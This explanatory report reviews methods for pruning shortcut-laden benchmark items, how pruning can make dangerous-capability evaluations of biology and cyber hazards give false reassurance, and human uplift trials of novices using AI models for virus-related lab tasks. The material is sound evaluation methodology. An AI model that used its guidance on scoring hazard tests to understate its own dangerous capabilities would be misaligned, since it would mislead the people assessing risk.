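On SNLI, a language inference dataset, AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000 and filtered the test items in the same way. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. To check how much of this drop came from having less training data, Le Bras and colleagues also trained the model on 92,000 items chosen at random. It scored 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains only about 4 of the 30 points. They also removed the most predictable items in a single pass, leaving a dataset of the same size. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on it, so AFLite's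 repeated filtering had removed considerably more of what the model could use.

Removing the same number of items at random is a necessary control even when nobody retrains a model, because a smaller test gives noisier scores and any subset will reorder some models by chance. The control does not rule out every other explanation, because a filter that removes easy items will lower scores more than random removal does, whether or not those items contain a shortcut.

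### Two pruned benchmarks

Brown and colleagues released a pruned version of VSI-Bench called VSI-Bench-Debiased. They built it with hand-written filters for each question type instead of the automated loop. The filters used answer statistics, such as how close an object's size was to the average for its kind, and removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions (54%).

The table shows the results for LLaVA-Video-7B after training on questions made from the same templates. The gap is the score with the video minus the blind score.

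| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 2,362 | – | – | 12.4 |
| Automated pruning within each question type | about 2,360 | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 2,362 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The filters mostly removed questions on which the video made little difference. The averages imply that the model scored about 64 on the removed questions with the video and 56 without it, a gap of only 9 points.

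Many shortcuts remain after pruning. On the pruned test, training raised the model's score by 17.4 points with the video and by 11.7 without it. The gain without the video is therefore 67% of the gain with it, compared with 92% on the full test. Pruning widened the gap between scores with and without the video by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, but changed it by less than one point for four of the seven models tested.

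The filter's own scores are a poor measure of success. In one of the automated runs, the filter ranked multiple-choice and numerical questions separately and removed 1,000 questions. The average bias score of the remaining questions fell steadily, but the gap stayed at 12.4, almost the same as after random removal (12.2).

Namjoo and colleagues used a similar loop, Audit-Prune, on the two-option version of TruthfulQA. Their probe is the six-feature classifier of answer wording, and they score each pair of answers as

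b = Σ |β_f| · |Δ_f|

The sum covers only the features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset overall. Δ_f is the difference between the true and the false answer on feature f, in standard deviations, and β_f is the weight the classifier gives that feature. Suppose true answers generally contain more negations and more words, and the classifier gives these features weights of 0.8 and 0.1. A pair whose true answer has two standard deviations more negations but fewer words gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, with nothing added for word count because it differs in the opposite direction from the dataset.

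Audit-Prune removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats this until the AUC is at or below a chosen limit, here 0.53. It then restores any removed pair that would not push the AUC over the limit. The result, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 476 of 790 pairs and has an AUC of 0.528, down from 0.715. When Namjoo and colleagues ranked the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. AFLite left an AUC of 0.603 at the same size, and random removal left it at 0.715.

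The low AUC is partly guaranteed because Audit-Prune removes pairs until the AUC is that low. The test with reversed cues, in which false answers have the style of true ones, provides more independent evidence. Five of the nine classifiers built on language models did significantly better on it after training on TruthfulQA-476 than after training on the full set. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below chance. The six-feature classifier again got every pair wrong, so the small remaining cue points the same way as before. The pruning also targeted only six features. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small language model trained on the answers alone reached 83% on the two-option test.

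Pruning did not greatly change which models did best. Across 14 open models, the ranking on TruthfulQA-476 had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with the ranking on the full test, where 1 means the same order. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. Only 14 models were tested, most of them small and old, so this is limited evidence about how current models would rank. Some change in ranking is also desirable, because a model that had relied on the cues more than others should drop.

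### What pruning costs

The most obvious loss is coverage. VSI-Bench-Debiased has less than half of the original questions, and the filters cut unevenly. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the share of direction questions that were easy rose from 22% to 55%. Brown and colleagues therefore released the set as a separate test instead of a replacement for VSI-Bench.

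Pruning can also introduce new artifacts. The size filter dropped objects whose size was close to the average for their kind, so a model that learned this could infer that a dishwasher in the pruned test is probably not the usual 90 cm. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their stress test on the pruned questions, but they recommend doing so for any refined version.

A filter mainly removes the artifacts that the models used to build it can exploit. After Ovcharov filtered the judges' exam with Claude Haiku 4.5, Haiku's choices-only score on the remaining questions was 20.4%, but GPT-5.6's was still 51.5%. Ovcharov advises filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain.

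Filtering also lowers the scores of the models used as filters more than those of other models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied AFLite to four test sets, using 18 models as the filter. A model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used the same base model, except for the weakest models, which were already near the bottom. Strong filters also lowered MultiNLI scores from 80–90% to 45% or less, leaving the models so close together that small differences could change their order.

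Some of the removed items were simply easy. On SNLI, AFLite lowered human accuracy from 88.1% to 77.8%, while RoBERTa's accuracy fell about three times as much. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may discard "genuinely easy examples". Phang and colleagues found that the original annotators had disagreed more often on the remaining items, some of which may be ambiguous or mislabelled. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) explains that too little balancing leaves misleading correlations in the data, while too much throws away meaningful information.

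A lower score after filtering does not prove that the original score was inflated. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed 43% of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, mainly because several leading open models all answered those questions correctly and with high confidence. Qwen2-72B's score fell from 84.1% to 74.3%. Only 4.4% of MMLU's questions met their criterion for being answerable from the options alone. Removing just those could not have lowered the score below 83.4%, so most of the drop came from other removals. Gupta and colleagues kept a random tenth of the easy questions so that the test would still reveal a future model that failed them, a sensible precaution for any pruned test.

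### Reporting a range in danger assessments

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, an inflated score can cause a false alarm or hide part of a real increase in capability between models. Pruning too much can instead produce a low score that gives false reassurance.

Suppose a test of hazardous biology has 400 four-option questions and no artifacts. A model knows the answers to 240 and guesses the rest, so it scores 70%. The evaluator then removes every question that the model answers correctly from the options alone. For 120 of the 240 questions it knows, the model can recognise the true statement without seeing the question. It also guesses 70 of the other 280 correctly, so the evaluator removes 190 questions. Of the 210 that remain, the model knows 90 and guesses 30 of the other 120 correctly, so its score falls to 57%.

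| Figure reported | Score | Skill after chance correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full test, 400 questions | 70% | 60% |
| 210 questions chosen at random | about 70% | about 60% |
| Pruned test, 210 questions | 57% | 43% |
| Best fixed rule | 27% | 3% |

With a danger threshold of 50% skill, the full test correctly places the model above the limit, but the pruned test places it below. The random subset shows that having fewer questions did not cause the drop in score. The fixed rule scores close to chance, which suggests that the model isn't using simple cues to answer correctly without the question, though it might be using more complicated ones.

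The choice of filter can also distort a comparison over time. Suppose the new model's true skill is 60%, and an older model knows two-thirds of what the new one knows, spread evenly over the questions, so its true skill is 40%. On the 210 questions left after filtering with the new model, the older model scores 29% and the new one 43%, which shrinks the rise from 20 points to 14. Filtering with the old model could make the rise look larger than it is. A fairer comparison would score both models on one fixed set of questions, filtered with several unrelated models.

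An evaluator should publish the full score, the pruned score and the best prior-only baseline together. O'Brien and colleagues made this possible for biology by releasing WMDP-Bio Robust alongside the full test. Readers also need to know how many questions are behind each score, which models were used as filters and what share of each topic survived pruning. Ovcharov recommends also reporting each model's choices-only score, minus what the model would score from its letter preferences alone.

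The two scores do not form a confidence interval. The pruned test may still contain artifacts, so the model's true capability may be lower than the pruned score. It may also be higher than the full score if the evaluator did not get the model's best performance. Each score also has sampling error, about 4.5 points either way for the full test's 400 questions and 6.7 for the pruned test's 210.

If both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, known artifacts probably don't affect the decision. If the threshold lies between them, as in this example, the evaluator needs a reframing test or new questions. Until then, it is safer to act on the full score, since wrongly clearing a dangerous model is usually worse than delaying a safe one. That reasoning is weaker when the full score barely exceeds what a fixed rule can achieve.

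Evaluators should remove only the shortcuts that would not help an attacker against real targets. Cues in the wording of answer options should go, because answer options exist only in the test. So should the cue created when planted flaws always sit halfway down a file, because no real target has this property. But if flaws are more common in code that handles outside input, a model that searches there first is using a pattern that also holds in real software. The evaluator should keep that advantage in the score, along with the help of a scaffold that selects code automatically. In doubtful cases, the evaluator can try the shortcut on targets that nobody prepared for a test.

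A test of hazardous knowledge should keep items that a model can answer without seeing the question because it recognises a true statement about a pathogen, since the model could presumably pass that knowledge on to an attacker. But a test of whether a model can diagnose a failed experiment should remove them.

### Studies of people working with a model

*Human uplift studies* measure how much better people do with a model than without one. They independently check whether models with high benchmark scores actually help people. Two studies published in February 2026 gave very different results.

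Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks.

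Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Too few people succeeded for this comparison to be very informative on its own, and the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. On cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. An analysis planned after the trial pooled the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to complete more steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

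*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

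The ratios are hard to compare because 55.3% of the internet group in the laboratory trial succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect success with models would have been only a 1.8-fold increase. Still, much of the contrast probably comes from the tasks, since a model can answer a written question for someone, but that person has to carry out the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks.

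The computer study is only a partly independent check on benchmark scores because it used benchmarks to measure success. Five of its eight problem sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, have answer options. If the wording of the options gives away some answers, and models notice this more often than people do, the cues would raise the measured uplift as well as the benchmark scores. Both groups had the same options, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The laboratory trial avoids the problem because it measured physical results, such as whether cells grew.

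A laboratory trial can test whether a high benchmark score translates into real harm, but it can't explain why novices gain little from a model that scores 80% on a knowledge test. The score may be inflated. The model may also have the knowledge, but the novices may have lacked something else or asked the wrong questions. Only a reframing test of the benchmark can show whether an artifact inflated the score.

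These studies are also slow and date quickly. Both studies tested models that were available in mid-2025, so neither can rule out a larger effect from current models or from users with more practice. An evaluator could use such a trial to find out what a given benchmark score means in practice, then repeat it when scores rise well beyond the range it covered.
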